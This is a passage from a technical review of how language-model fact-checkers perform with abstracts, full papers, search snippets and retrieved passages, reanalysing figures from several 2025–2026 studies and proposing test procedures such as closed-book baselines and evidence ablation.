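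Another check is to change the evidence instead of deleting it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B false claims along with articles that refuted them. The model's accuracy on the English claims was about 80%. It fell to about 56% when Shah deleted many of the most relevant sentences, and to between 17% and 22% when Shah instead substituted misleading details in such sentences, depending on how many were changed. A model that ignored the articles would have kept its verdicts in both cases. So Llama 3.1 8B, which looked the least dependent on evidence in FAE, does respond strongly when the content of the text changes.

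### Telling the model to check the passage

Instructing the model to check the text carefully can backfire, depending on the wording. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a passage with the right answer, one with a planted false answer and one with no answer.

The ordinary prompt let the models use both the passage and their own knowledge. The "Verify" prompt told them to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, to base the answer mainly on it, and to abstain if it wasn't good enough.

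On events from before the models' training ended, the Verify prompt made all five tested models more likely to adopt the false answer. The share of false answers adopted rose from 33.9% to 87.0% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1. When the passages were true, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. When asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in 2021, o4-mini accepted the name planted in the false passage but abstained when the passage gave the correct one.

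On later events, the prompt raised false answers only for o4-mini. Three of the six models adopted fewer of them, mostly by abstaining more.

The increase seems to have come from the instruction to prefer the passage, not the instruction to check it. On 902 of the later questions, o4-mini adopted 82.3% of the false answers with the ordinary prompt and 97.3% when told to prefer the passage without checking it. It adopted 95.6% with the Verify prompt, which asks for both. The prompts also differed in other wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect exactly.

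Lai and Huang wanted true answers, so they counted it as a failure when a model followed a false passage. But a claim checker should follow its source even when the source is wrong, so a low adoption rate would be worrying.

Abstaining on a true passage is a mistake, and in a claim checker it would appear as a needless "not enough information" (NEI) verdict. The passages came without any source, so a model told to check that they were trustworthy had little evidence to use. It is safer to ask only whether the text supports the claim, and to ask about the source's quality separately.

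As a remedy, Lai and Huang warned the models that the passage might be misleading and told them to trust their own knowledge. This restored the correct answer in 546 of the 552 cases where GPT-5.1 had switched from the correct answer to a planted one. The same instruction would harm a claim checker, because it tells the model to put its memory ahead of the source.

### A minimal check

Three additional runs will catch most of these problems.

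The simplest check is a closed-book baseline, in which the checker gets its normal instructions but no evidence, so every "supports" or "contradicts" is an error. Repeating the run with an instruction to answer from general knowledge shows which claims the model can judge correctly without evidence. Results with evidence are more informative when the tester reports those claims separately. Passing the closed-book run isn't enough. The model that Qiu and colleagues trained on markers recognised missing evidence every time, but it almost never answered "not enough information" (NEI) when related text left a claim open.

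For the ablated run, the tester takes claims that the checker got right with the evidence and deletes the sentences it cited, along with any others that annotators marked as evidence. As a control, the tester can delete the same number of irrelevant sentences from another copy, which should leave the verdict unchanged. A person needs to read the remaining text only when the verdict on the ablated copy didn't change, to check whether that text still justifies it. If the checker kept 30 of 100 verdicts and the remaining text still justified 18 of them, the failure rate is 12%, not 30%.

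The third run uses claims newer than the model's training data. These claims also need a closed-book baseline, because the model may still be able to judge some of them from what it already knows. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025. Depending on the model and the measure, 17% to 29% of the claims may have been checkable from prior knowledge. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), models without internet access correctly answered 3.5% to 21.5% of questions about news from after their training, some of them by reasoning from background knowledge.

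Comparing accuracy on old and new claims is less reliable, because one set may be harder. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was 70% on claims from before 2024 and 49% on the newest ones. In *CAAFC* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B with retrieved evidence did about as well on 196 claims from after its release as on older ones. It may have relied on the evidence, or the new claims may have been easier.

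If the checker searches the web, the tester also has to limit it to pages published before the claim. Lu and Setiawan found that accuracy on AVeriTeC was 78.2% with this limit and 84.4% without it. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight and the rest to many claims having little evidence under the limit. The equivalent precaution for a claim about a cited paper is to exclude later commentary on that paper.

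## Comparing verdicts from abstracts with verdicts from full papers

DeepSciVerify, a two-stage pipeline that Sadeghi and colleagues described in May 2026, provides some of the most detailed figures on how much a claim checker gains by reading beyond the abstract. They report a gain of 4.5 percentage points, but the underlying counts don't establish whether reading the full papers caused it.

### How DeepSciVerify reads a paper

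The pipeline opens the paper only if GPT-5.4 answers NEI on the abstract, and an older model, GPT-4, then judges the claim from passages. In symbols,

final verdict = f₁(claim, abstract) if f₁ is "supports" or "contradicts", and f₂(claim, passages) otherwise,

where f₁ is GPT-5.4's verdict and f₂ is GPT-4's. GPT-4 may also answer NEI.

The software keeps at most the two passages closest in meaning to the claim. It is unclear how much of the paper these cover, because Sadeghi and colleagues give the passage size as 5,000 tokens in their main text but 3,000 characters in their list of settings. Two passages could cover most of a short paper at the larger size, or about two pages at the smaller.

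Their definition of a full text is also loose. The software accepts any document with at least 1,500 characters that isn't a correction or a similar notice. An abstract of 285 words, the average in the knee arthritis trials, has about 1,900 characters, so a publisher's page that shows only the abstract could pass. About three-quarters of the full texts came from PubMed Central, where this is unlikely. A language model found the rest through web searches.

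### Why a cautious model reads first

Sadeghi and colleagues chose the models based on their verdicts on the 565 SCitance claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly labelled 81% of the supported claims but only 56% of the open ones. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude on open claims (81%) but worse on supported ones (62%). GPT-4 was the most even, correctly labelling 74% of the open claims, 81% of the supported ones and 86% of the contradicted ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labelled 61% of the open claims.

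GPT-5.4's unnecessary NEI verdicts do less harm when it is the first of two readers than when it is the only one, because an NEI sends the claim on to the second stage. A groundless "supports" at the first stage is worse, since the software then never looks for the full paper. The sample contained 163 open claims, meaning claims that the abstract doesn't settle. At the measured rates, GPT-5.4 would pass about 132 of them to the second stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pass on about 91 and decide the other 72 or so from the abstract alone.

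The first model's recall on open claims limits how much the full text can help, because a better retriever or a stronger second model has no effect on claims that never reach the second stage.

### Recounting the test results

Sadeghi and colleagues then ran the models on the 91 claims they had held back for testing. The counts below are inferred from the percentages they reported, which are also shown.

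| Model | Abstract only | Likely count | Passages added after an NEI | Likely count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 74 of 90 | 81.3% | 74 of 91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 67 of 90 | 79.1% | 72 of 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4% | 67 of 90 | 75.8% | 69 of 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% | 73 of 90 | 82.4% | 75 of 91 |
| DeepSciVerify (GPT-5.4, then GPT-4) | – | – | 86.7% | 78 of 90 |

One of the 91 claims probably dropped out of some runs, perhaps because a model returned an answer the software couldn't read. The abstract-only score of 82.2% matches 74 correct answers out of 90, but no whole number out of 91 (74 gives 81.3% and 75 gives 82.4%). Every other abstract-only score also fits 90. The scores with passages fit 91, except DeepSciVerify's own.

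If so, GPT-4 didn't get worse when it received passages. It got 74 claims right both times, and the apparent fall of 0.9 points comes from dividing by 91 instead of 90. DeepSciVerify's lead of 4.5 points over GPT-4 with abstracts amounts to four claims.

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude from these results that full text works best when a system uses it selectively. Their comparison can't show this, because no model read every paper in full or even received passages for every claim. Every model in the "full-text" rows read the abstract first and received passages only if it had answered NEI. DeepSciVerify differs from GPT-5.4 with passages mainly in that GPT-4 takes over at the second stage, and that change accounts for about six claims.

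### What happened to the 30 escalated claims

GPT-5.4 settled 61 of the 91 claims from the abstract, 57 of them correctly. The other 30 went to the second stage:

| Result of the second stage | Claims |
|---|---|
| Correct "supports" or "contradicts" | 13 |
| Correctly left as NEI | 9 |
| Wrongly left as NEI | 1 |
| Wrong "supports" or "contradicts" | 7 |

SCitance's labels are based on the abstracts alone, so the abstract was enough in all 13 corrected cases, and GPT-5.4 had been too cautious. The corrections therefore don't prove that the papers contained something the abstracts lacked.

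GPT-4 may have corrected these verdicts by using the passages, which often state a finding more plainly than the abstract. But its prompt also included the abstract, and GPT-4 answers NEI less often than GPT-5.4 when given an abstract. Some or all of the 13 corrections could therefore have come from GPT-4 judging the same abstract differently. GPT-5.4 got about five more claims right when it read the passages itself, which suggests that they helped somewhat. Sending the 30 claims to GPT-4 with the abstract and no passages would separate these explanations, but Sadeghi and colleagues don't report such a control.

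The gain is also small compared with the variation between runs. GPT-5.4 made only four errors among the claims it settled early, so it must have left at least 13 of the 17 open claims unsettled. With its 57 correct early verdicts, that makes at least 70 correct first-stage verdicts out of 91. In the separate abstract-only run, it got 67 of 90 right. This difference is nearly as large as the four-claim lead, though the abstracts or settings may have differed between the two runs.

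### Did the labels penalise correct verdicts?

In the same counts, the pipeline gave ten final NEI verdicts, nine of them correct. Seventeen claims have the label NEI, so it must have wrongly given a definite verdict on the other eight.

| Label, based on the abstract | Claims | Pipeline agreed | Pipeline disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports or contradicts | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| NEI | 17 | 9 | 8 |

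Eight of its 12 errors are therefore on claims that the abstract could not resolve but the full paper could. A second published score, which measures only whether the system separated supported claims from all others, implies that at least six of those eight verdicts were "supports".

We would expect this if the labels are wrong for the full papers. Wadden and colleagues point out that a cited article should support the sentence that cites it unless the citing authors made a mistake. If the abstract doesn't contain the support, the body of the paper often will.

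But ordinary model errors would produce a similar number. When both models read only abstracts, GPT-5.4 gave a definite verdict on 19% of the open claims among the 565, and GPT-4 did so on 26%. If the two models err independently, these rates predict about seven groundless verdicts on 17 open claims. The observed number was eight, so the counts are consistent with either explanation.

The full papers could change the pipeline's score a great deal. If they settle all eight claims and the pipeline judged those correctly, it was right on 87 of 91 claims, or 96%. If those eight verdicts were wrong and the papers settle the nine claims the pipeline left open, it was right on 70 of 91, or 77%.

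### When full papers make the answers worse

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, testing 24 models on a related task. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions based on 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose volunteers combine the results of medical studies. Each question asks whether an outcome, such as the rate of strokes, is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another.

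The model reads the studies that the reviewers used and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. An answer is correct if it matches the reviewers' conclusion, and the best model, DeepSeek V3, was correct 62% of the time. Matching a review requires more than checking a claim against one source, because the model may have to weigh studies that are weak or that disagree with each other.

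In one experiment, each model answered the questions with full papers where the team had them, then with abstracts alone. The strongest models usually did better with full papers. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8 points higher with them, a difference of about 14 questions. Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a model trained for medicine, scored 24.8 points higher with abstracts, a difference of about 70 questions.

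Polzak and colleagues attribute the losses to input length. A full paper contains everything in the abstract, so a perfect reader would do at least as well with it, but a model can miss the relevant result among thousands of other words. Their other results fit this explanation, since accuracy fell on the questions with the longest source texts, except among models with more than 100 billion parameters. Models with 32 billion parameters stayed above 50% accuracy until the texts reached about 15,000 tokens. Those with 70 to 72 billion fell below 50% at 11,000 to 15,000 tokens, mainly because the medical models in that group did badly.

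Two details of the set-up probably made HuatuoGPT-o1-70B's loss larger. The team limited it to 16,000 tokens at a time, compared with 131,000 for DeepSeek R1. When the papers exceeded a model's limit, the software gave it one piece at a time and had it revise its answer after each. A model could therefore reach the right answer from an early piece, then change it after reading a later piece that lacked the relevant result.

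HuatuoGPT-o1-70B also failed to give one of the five permitted answers in more than 40% of its responses in the main test, and the scoring counted these responses as wrong. Shorter inputs may have helped it follow the required format, in which case the 24.8 points partly measure formatting. An unreadable verdict is also useless to someone checking a claim, but asking again for a valid answer may be enough to fix it.

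### Questions that MedEvidence left out

The gain for DeepSeek R1 probably understates what full papers can add. The benchmark draws on 329 articles, but the team had the full text of only 114. For the other 215, the "full-text" run used the same abstract as the abstract-only run. If a third of the questions had additional text and scores on the rest stayed the same, an average gain of 4.8 points would mean a gain of about 14 points on that third.

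The rule for keeping a question has a similar effect. In a Cochrane review, each study has a weight that reflects how much it contributes to the combined result. Annotators kept a question only if at least 75% of the total weight came from studies whose available text gave numbers for both treatments and statistical details of the difference between them.

Most of the discarded questions were removed because an abstract omitted the outcome or mentioned it without clear statistics. A full paper would help most with these questions, but the team had to drop them when the paper was behind a paywall. The benchmark therefore can't be used to measure what a checker loses by not reading such papers. The harm from longer text to some models is still measurable, because it appears on the questions that remain.

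### More findings but no better summaries

Di Bernardo and Cheeseman tried using full papers in Affinage, their system for summarising what each human gene does. Normally one model extracts findings from abstracts, and a second writes the summary from those findings. In their test on 100 genes, the first model read the full text of the papers they could obtain, which were fewer than half of the total.

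For the 76 genes with a substantive summary in both versions, the version that used full papers where available yielded 1,075 findings, 16.2% more than the 925 from abstracts. If every full paper had been available and the missing ones had yielded findings at the same rate, the increase would have been about 35%.

The extra findings didn't produce better summaries, at least as judged by a language model. It preferred the full-text version for 20 genes and the abstract version for 24, and rated 33 as ties. With only 44 clear preferences, the true rate of preference for full text, excluding ties, could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%.

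For claim checking, the number of findings matters more than the quality of the summary. A short summary of a gene can be good even if it leaves out most experimental details, but a claim may depend on one of the 150 additional findings, and a checker that reads only abstracts would have to answer NEI. The judge may also have been biased against the full-text version. In the system's other comparisons, the judge had to choose which text the retrieved literature supported better. If it saw only abstracts in this comparison too, findings from the body of a paper would have looked unsupported.

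Reading the full papers took about 15 times as many tokens as reading the abstracts. The whole project cost $2,505 for more than 19,000 genes, and by the published cost ratio the reading stage accounted for roughly $740 of that. At 15 times the price, reading full papers would cost about $11,000, or less than 60 cents per gene.

### Finding the right passage in a long paper

RefVerifier, the tool for peer reviewers, normally has one model read the whole cited paper, pick out the relevant passages and give a verdict in a single step. Mocan and colleagues tested this with gpt-5.6-terra in 2026. For 98% of claims about abstracts, the model's top three passages included at least one that annotators had marked. For claims about full papers, the figure was only 68%.

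The 30-point gap has causes besides length. The abstracts came from SciFact, whose claims are short and carefully written, while the full papers came from Citation-Integrity, whose claims are unedited citation sentences. Three passages also cover much of an abstract but very little of a paper, so a poor choice of passages is more likely to succeed by luck on an abstract.

A second experiment gives a better idea of what a missed passage costs. For the same 100 citations from Citation-Integrity, each model gave verdicts from the passages that annotators had marked, and then from the top three that RefVerifier's software had found. These are the shares it got right when "partially supported" counts as support:

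| Model and reasoning effort | Annotators' passages | Software's top three | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano, high | 65% | 58% | 7 |
| gpt-5.4-mini, medium | 62% | 52% | 10 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 64% | 47% | 17 |
| gpt-5.6-terra, medium | 73% | 64% | 9 |

Better retrieval could recover at most these losses. Even with the right passages, gpt-5.6-terra disagreed with Citation-Integrity's labels on 27 of the 100 citations, partly because those labels don't match RefVerifier's verdicts well. More reasoning didn't help much. At high effort, the model scored 72% with the annotators' passages and 62% with the software's.

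Mocan and colleagues also ran the whole tool on eight manuscripts, and it agreed with a single annotator on 71% of verdicts. In most of the disagreements, the tool answered "partially supported" and the annotator answered "supported". They didn't repeat the run with abstracts, so the 71% doesn't show how much the full papers contributed. Affinage does compare abstracts with full papers, but it doesn't produce verdicts on claims.

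### What decides whether the full paper helps

What matters most is whether the text given to the model contains the answer. Wang and colleagues collected statements from dictyBase, including one that a certain gene's activity in an amoeba rises from a low level to a peak at 20 hours. The full paper reports this pattern, but the abstract describes the study only in general terms, so even a more capable model couldn't find the pattern there.

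When the answer is in the body of a paper, the checker still has to find it. In DeepSciVerify, selecting passages by similarity of meaning gave 78 correct verdicts out of 90, while having GPT-5.4 select lines from the paper gave 75. Sadeghi and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 chose text that was on topic but didn't establish the claim, which led GPT-4 to answer "supports" too readily. The difference is too small to show that one method is better, but it does show that two systems that both "use the full text" can give different verdicts on the same paper.

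Giving the model the whole paper avoids this choice but demands more of the model. The input limits that hampered HuatuoGPT-o1-70B don't necessarily apply to newer models. Affinage's full-text run allowed a million tokens at once, enough for dozens of papers. But a model that can take in a whole paper can still overlook a sentence in it, as gpt-5.6-terra apparently did for some of the 32% of citations where it returned no annotated passage. To find out whether length is the problem, testers can give the model the annotated passage alone, then the same passage within the full paper. If the verdict is right only in the first case, the checker needs shorter inputs.

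### When escalation is worth its cost

*Escalation* means fetching and reading more of the source when a first reading leaves the claim unsettled. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) proposes, as a general rule, gathering more evidence only when its estimated value exceeds its cost. For a claim checker, that cost has to include the wrong verdicts that further reading produces.

Let r be the share of escalated claims that change from NEI to a correct definite verdict, and w the share that change to a wrong one. Let B be the value of a correct verdict to the user, H the harm of a wrong one, and C the cost of fetching and reading the paper. Escalation pays when

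rB − wH > C.

In DeepSciVerify's test, 13 of the 30 escalated claims got correct verdicts (r = 13/30) and 7 got wrong ones (w = 7/30). If a correct verdict saves a user 10 minutes of reading and a wrong one wastes 30 minutes later, escalation saves 130 minutes and wastes 210. Leaving the claims as NEI would then have been better, even if fetching the papers were free. But at least four of the seven "wrong" verdicts were on claims labelled NEI from the abstract alone. If four of the seven are correct according to the full papers, escalation saves 170 minutes and wastes 90. A developer who relied on the published labels might therefore turn off escalation when it is useful.

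Fetching a full paper is usually quick. Sadeghi and colleagues needed about 2 seconds for the median paper and 12 seconds on average, although one in 20 took almost a minute or longer. In RefVerifier, retrieving references typically took up most of the 11 minutes needed for a manuscript. For an author with 40 references, a few minutes of waiting matters much less than one wrong verdict. Time becomes a reason to fetch fewer full papers mainly in projects the size of Affinage, where it makes sense to start with claims about subgroups, methods or secondary outcomes, because abstracts often omit these details.

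DeepSciVerify's rule never opens the full paper after the abstract yields a definite verdict, so it can't catch an abstract that overstates its paper. Its 57 correct verdicts out of 61 don't rule out this problem, because the labels come from the same abstracts. A checker should also open the paper after a "supports" verdict on the kinds of claim for which abstracts are unreliable, such as exact numbers. For the remaining "supports" verdicts, developers can check a random sample against the full papers. If they check 60 and find no errors, the true error rate among those verdicts is probably below 5%.

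Searching should stop when it no longer brings in new text. Pavlíček and colleagues describe an earlier system, FIRE, that either gave a verdict or searched again at each step. Its developers found that forcing it to search more raised the cost without improving accuracy, and that small models kept repeating nearly identical queries. A second attempt is more likely to help if it does something different, such as searching the methods section or giving the model the whole paper instead of two passages.

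The software also has to confirm that it fetched the correct, complete document. In an audit of RefVerifier's downloads, 93% of the PDFs matched the cited work. Reviewers who tried the tool reported that it sometimes retrieved only the first pages of a paywalled paper and then returned "not supported", which it defines as direct evidence against the claim. If the document is wrong or incomplete, the checker should keep the NEI verdict from the abstract and record the failed access.

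## Comparing search snippets and retrieved passages with whole documents

DeepSciVerify and RefVerifier start from a citation, which identifies the paper to read. A claim checker that searches the web has to find the right page, open it and judge the claim against it. It can fail at any of these steps, and each failure needs a different fix.

### Not found, not opened or misjudged

*Retrieved but Not Read* (October 2026) gives an example from August 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna checked the claim that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and called the claim accurate, citing PayPal's own site. The claim had been out of date since 1 March, when Enrique Lores took over as CEO. Readers can't tell from the answer alone whether the search failed or the model misread a page, but they can see from the log that it read none.

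| Failure | What the log shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The search never found the right page | The page is missing from every list of results | The queries, the search engine or the collection |
| The model didn't open the page | The page is in the results, but the model never requested it | The pipeline, which can open the page automatically |
| The model read the page and misjudged the claim | The text that settles the claim reached the model, but the verdict is wrong | The model, the prompt or any rules applied afterwards |

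To use this table, the tester has to know which passage settles each claim. A record that the model opened the page doesn't show that it received that passage, because the software may have cut the page off earlier. In a pipeline that selects passages automatically, the second failure happens when the search finds the right passage but the selection step drops it.

Software can also produce a wrong verdict from the right text. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example of a false claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's reasoning used the right sentence and correctly treated the claim as refuted, but its verdict field said "supported". A rule then changed the verdict to NEI because there was no supporting passage, an error that more searching wouldn't have prevented.

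### How often models stop at snippets

*Retrieved but Not Read* tests models on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company revenues and drug labels. For 223 of them, the researchers saved a list of ten search results that included a page with the current answer. Seven model configurations received the same lists and could open pages. The prompts included open questions, claims to check and requests for citations.

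| Model | Answered without opening a page | Answers whose citation contradicts them | Accuracy on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 3.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 1.0% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 56.5% | 6.4% | 89.6% |
| gemma-4-31b | 64.6% | 4.9% | 92.0% |
| qwen3-8b | 76.0% | 9.4% | 85.8% |

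Searching helped every model, even those that rarely opened a page. Their accuracy on claims rose by 27 to 42 points compared with answering from memory. The accuracy figures leave out questions that the model declined to answer.

Errors were more common when the model had read only snippets:

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Answers whose citation contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 87 of 1,366 (6.4%) | 62 of 962 (6.4%) |
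| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 17 of 990 (1.7%) | 11 of 683 (1.6%) |
| Opened a page and cited it | 8 of 632 (1.3%) | 29 of 1,258 (2.3%) |

These rates may be lower than in ordinary use because most prompts required a fixed final line that allowed "cannot verify". In a separate test without search, adding such a line cut Luna's false endorsements by 17.5 points.

The citations also offer an easy way to catch outdated answers. When the prompt was an open question with a request for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers contradicted them, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. Software that compared each cited page with the answer would catch most of these errors and raise few false alarms.

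### Is the snippet to blame?

The models chose when to open a page, so the difference in error rates doesn't show that reading pages prevents errors. Weaker models may skip pages more often. Suppose opening a page has no effect on accuracy, and a weak model is wrong 8% of the time and a strong one 1%. The weak model skips pages on 76% of its answers and the strong one on 10%. If each gives 1,000 answers, the pooled error rate is still 7.2% without a page and 2.5% with one.

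The gap also depends on the subject. Among the six open-weights configurations, sports answers based only on snippets were outdated 20.2% of the time (53 of 262), compared with 2.1% (1 of 48) when the model opened and cited a page. Without these sports answers, the overall rates would be about 3.1% and 1.2%, a much smaller gap.

Sports snippets are unusually misleading because they often include both the old club and the new one. The old club appeared in the snippets for 70% of the sports facts and the new club for 72%. For company finances, the snippets included the current value 90% of the time. For drug labels, they included the current text for only 5 of 62 facts, so a checker that reads only snippets should nearly always answer "not enough information" (NEI) to claims about new label text.

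Good snippets may often be enough to judge a claim. Luna judged 97.5% of claims correctly with OpenAI's own search, up from 89.6% with the saved results, even though it answered 53.6% of prompts without opening a page. The search results differed, so this doesn't show that reading less helped.

The researchers also put the right page directly into the prompt. They used 50 claims that gave an athlete's former club, all of them false, and counted how often three models endorsed them:

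| Model | No evidence | Search results, with the option to open pages | Wikipedia page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

gemma-4-31b failed 14 times with search results, each time without having opened a page. It made no such errors when it was given the page, so its problem was failing to open pages rather than misreading them. qwen3-8b still endorsed eight false claims when given the page. It made only one error without evidence, but a model that rejected every claim or declined to answer would do even better on this test, so that result isn't a sign of skill.

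Putting the page in the prompt also removes the misleading snippets, so the experiment can't show how much harm the snippets did. To find out, testers could give a model the snippets alone, with no way to open pages, and then the same snippets plus the page.

An analysis of the internal layers of three of the models suggests why they sometimes misjudge a page they are given. The researchers gave each model a list of facts naming a player's old club, with and without the player's current Wikipedia page, and estimated how highly each layer scored each club. When a model failed, the page had still raised the new club's score but had not lowered the old club's score enough. Given a page that placed Anthony Gordon at Barcelona, qwen3-8b dropped the old answer, Newcastle United, but gpt-oss-20b kept it.

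Repeating the question after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failures on a harder task, which was to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. The researchers reran only the failures, so a second attempt might have corrected some of the 41 even without the repeated question.

### Passages or pages when space is limited

*Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, although the task was answering questions, not checking claims. The researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the same questions and the same limit on text, and changed only how they chose the text. At limits from 256 to 6,144 tokens, accuracy was 3.5 to 8.2 points higher with the best-ranked passages than with the best-ranked whole pages. Passages also did better than search snippets at every limit tested.

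A whole page fills much of the input with unrelated text. The advantage of passages shrank above about 8,000 tokens, because most of the useful evidence then fit whether the input was passages or whole pages. Current models accept far longer inputs, so passages matter most when cost or a small model limits the input.

The result may not carry over to claims that depend on context. In the zelmorin example, the misleading snippet left out the words "In an earlier pilot study", and a badly cut passage could do the same. A checker also can't conclude from a few passages that a paper never addresses a claim.

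### When there is more text to search

Pavlíček and colleagues tested how the size of the collection a checker searches affects it. They used the same 293 claims with two collections, drawing the claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. The small collection contained only evidence that annotators had selected. The full one contained about 21 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 55 million passages from archived web pages. With both collections, Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 read at most eight passages per claim.

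| Claims | Accuracy, small collection | Accuracy, full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% |

Always answering "contradicts" would have scored 66% on the AVeriTeC claims, because two-thirds of them are false. The next table counts errors on claims for which annotators had recorded evidence:

| What happened to the evidence | Errors, small collection | Errors, full collection |
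|---|---|---|
| It wasn't in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| It was in the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but the selection step dropped some of it | 2 | 3 |
| All of it reached the model, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The software failed | 4 | 2 |

With the small collection, the model had received all the necessary evidence in 56 of the 62 errors. With the full collection, the evidence was missing or not found in 65 of the 90 errors.

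That doesn't prove that poor searching caused those 65 errors. All 37 cases of missing evidence came from AVeriTeC, where the researchers tracked whether the pages annotators had cited were available. The checker was right on 23 of 60 claims (38%) when a cited page was missing from the collection and on 13 of 39 (33%) when all of them were there. Having the pages available didn't make a correct verdict more likely, perhaps because the search delivered every cited page to the model for only six claims.

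The Wikipedia claims show even more clearly that retrieving more of the evidence doesn't always produce more correct verdicts. Of 128 claims with recorded evidence, the model received the complete evidence for 127 with the small collection and 109 with the full one, but it got 101 right both times. Other passages may have made up for the missing evidence, or the model may have already known the answers. A closed-book run would help distinguish these explanations.

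Almost all the accuracy lost on Wikipedia came from claims labelled NEI (not enough information). The model got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collection but only 14 with the full one. For 39 of them, the small collection contained nothing on the subject, which made NEI an easy answer, and the model got 38 right. For the other 26, it contained evidence about a related claim, and the model got only 11 right. The full collection has pages on the subject of every claim, and the model tended to treat related text as proof. More text can therefore lower accuracy by making it harder to recognise when the evidence is insufficient.

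Some of those verdicts may have been right, however. FEVER's annotators missed some evidence, so a full search could have found support for a claim they labelled NEI. Nobody has checked the 48 definite verdicts that the model gave on these claims when it had the full collection.

More elaborate searching didn't recover the loss. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, a version that chose its own searches was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a version that searched once. It also made nearly nine model calls per claim instead of about one. The result could be different with a larger model.

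### Web interfaces and supplied papers

*PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots that had to fetch papers against the same models given the full text. Each query contained several paper addresses, each with a claim about what that paper covers, such as that it proposes scaling laws for a certain kind of model. A query failed if any verdict was wrong or missing.

| Model | Three claims, web interface | Three claims, full text supplied | Ten claims, web interface |
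|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% failed | 3% failed | 63% failed |
| GPT-5 | 12% failed | 1% failed | 72% failed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% failed | 3% failed | 54% failed |

These figures describe 2025 systems that OpenAI and Google have since replaced. They also aren't error rates for single claims. If a share F of queries with n claims fails, and errors are independent, the error rate per claim is

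e = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n).

Assuming independent errors, GPT-5's error rate per verdict was about 4% with three claims per query and 12% with ten. At a constant 4%, only about 35% of the ten-claim queries would have failed, so longer lists made each verdict less reliable. Errors probably weren't independent, though, because a refusal can spoil several verdicts at once.

Wu and colleagues observed that the chatbots read the abstract first and often stopped before reaching a point made later in the paper. The chatbots also fetched many unrequested pages, which added conflicting text. Some failures were wrong verdicts, but in others the chatbot reported that it couldn't find the paper or refused to judge the claim. A tester should count these kinds of failure separately.

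Having the full text may not explain the whole gap. The researchers supplied it through the programming interface, whose instructions and computing limits can differ from the public chatbot's. When extracting details such as figure captions from a paper in a separate task, GPT-5 failed 73% of the time in the chatbot but was right 88% to 92% of the time with search tools through the programming interface. The 1% to 3% failure rates are also a poor guide to performance on harder claims, because a full paper nearly always makes its topic clear and the test had no NEI verdict.

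### Passages chosen by experts or by software

Reisle and colleagues measured how well a checker works with passages that software selects from a full paper. Their pipeline for CIViC-Fact, the cancer dataset in which most claims need more than the abstract, splits each paper into 1,000-character passages and gives the checker the five that a ranking model scores highest. Human reviewers judged the selection successful in 70 of 75 cases.

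The checker was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on CIViC-Fact. It was right 89% of the time on the evidence supplied with the dataset, much of which experts had chosen, and up to 85% of the time on passages the software chose. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Gemini 2.5 scored 72% on the supplied evidence.

The second test left out the NEI claims, which made up 34% of the first, so the difference between 89% and 85% doesn't reliably measure how much automatic selection lowers accuracy. If the checker got 95% of the NEI claims right, it must have got about 86% of the others right, and automatic selection lowered accuracy by about one point. If it got only 80% of the NEI claims right, it must have got about 94% of the others right, and accuracy fell by nearly nine points. Reporting recall for each verdict would show how large the drop was.

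The fine-tuned model also had an advantage over the others because more than half of the test claims were altered or generated, and its training data included claims made the same way. Its results on real database entries are therefore more informative. People found seven errors in 90 random entries, four among the 14 the model flagged and three among the 76 it didn't. The model seems useful for deciding what to review first, but seven errors are too few to estimate how many it would miss.

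An expert reviewed all 278 flagged entries from a larger run, but 33 of them, about one in eight, had to be set aside because the flag gave no evidence about whether the entry was wrong. Either the downloaded file contained only an abstract, or the information was missing from the main text, for example because it was in an image or a supplementary table.

### When the search finds the answer key

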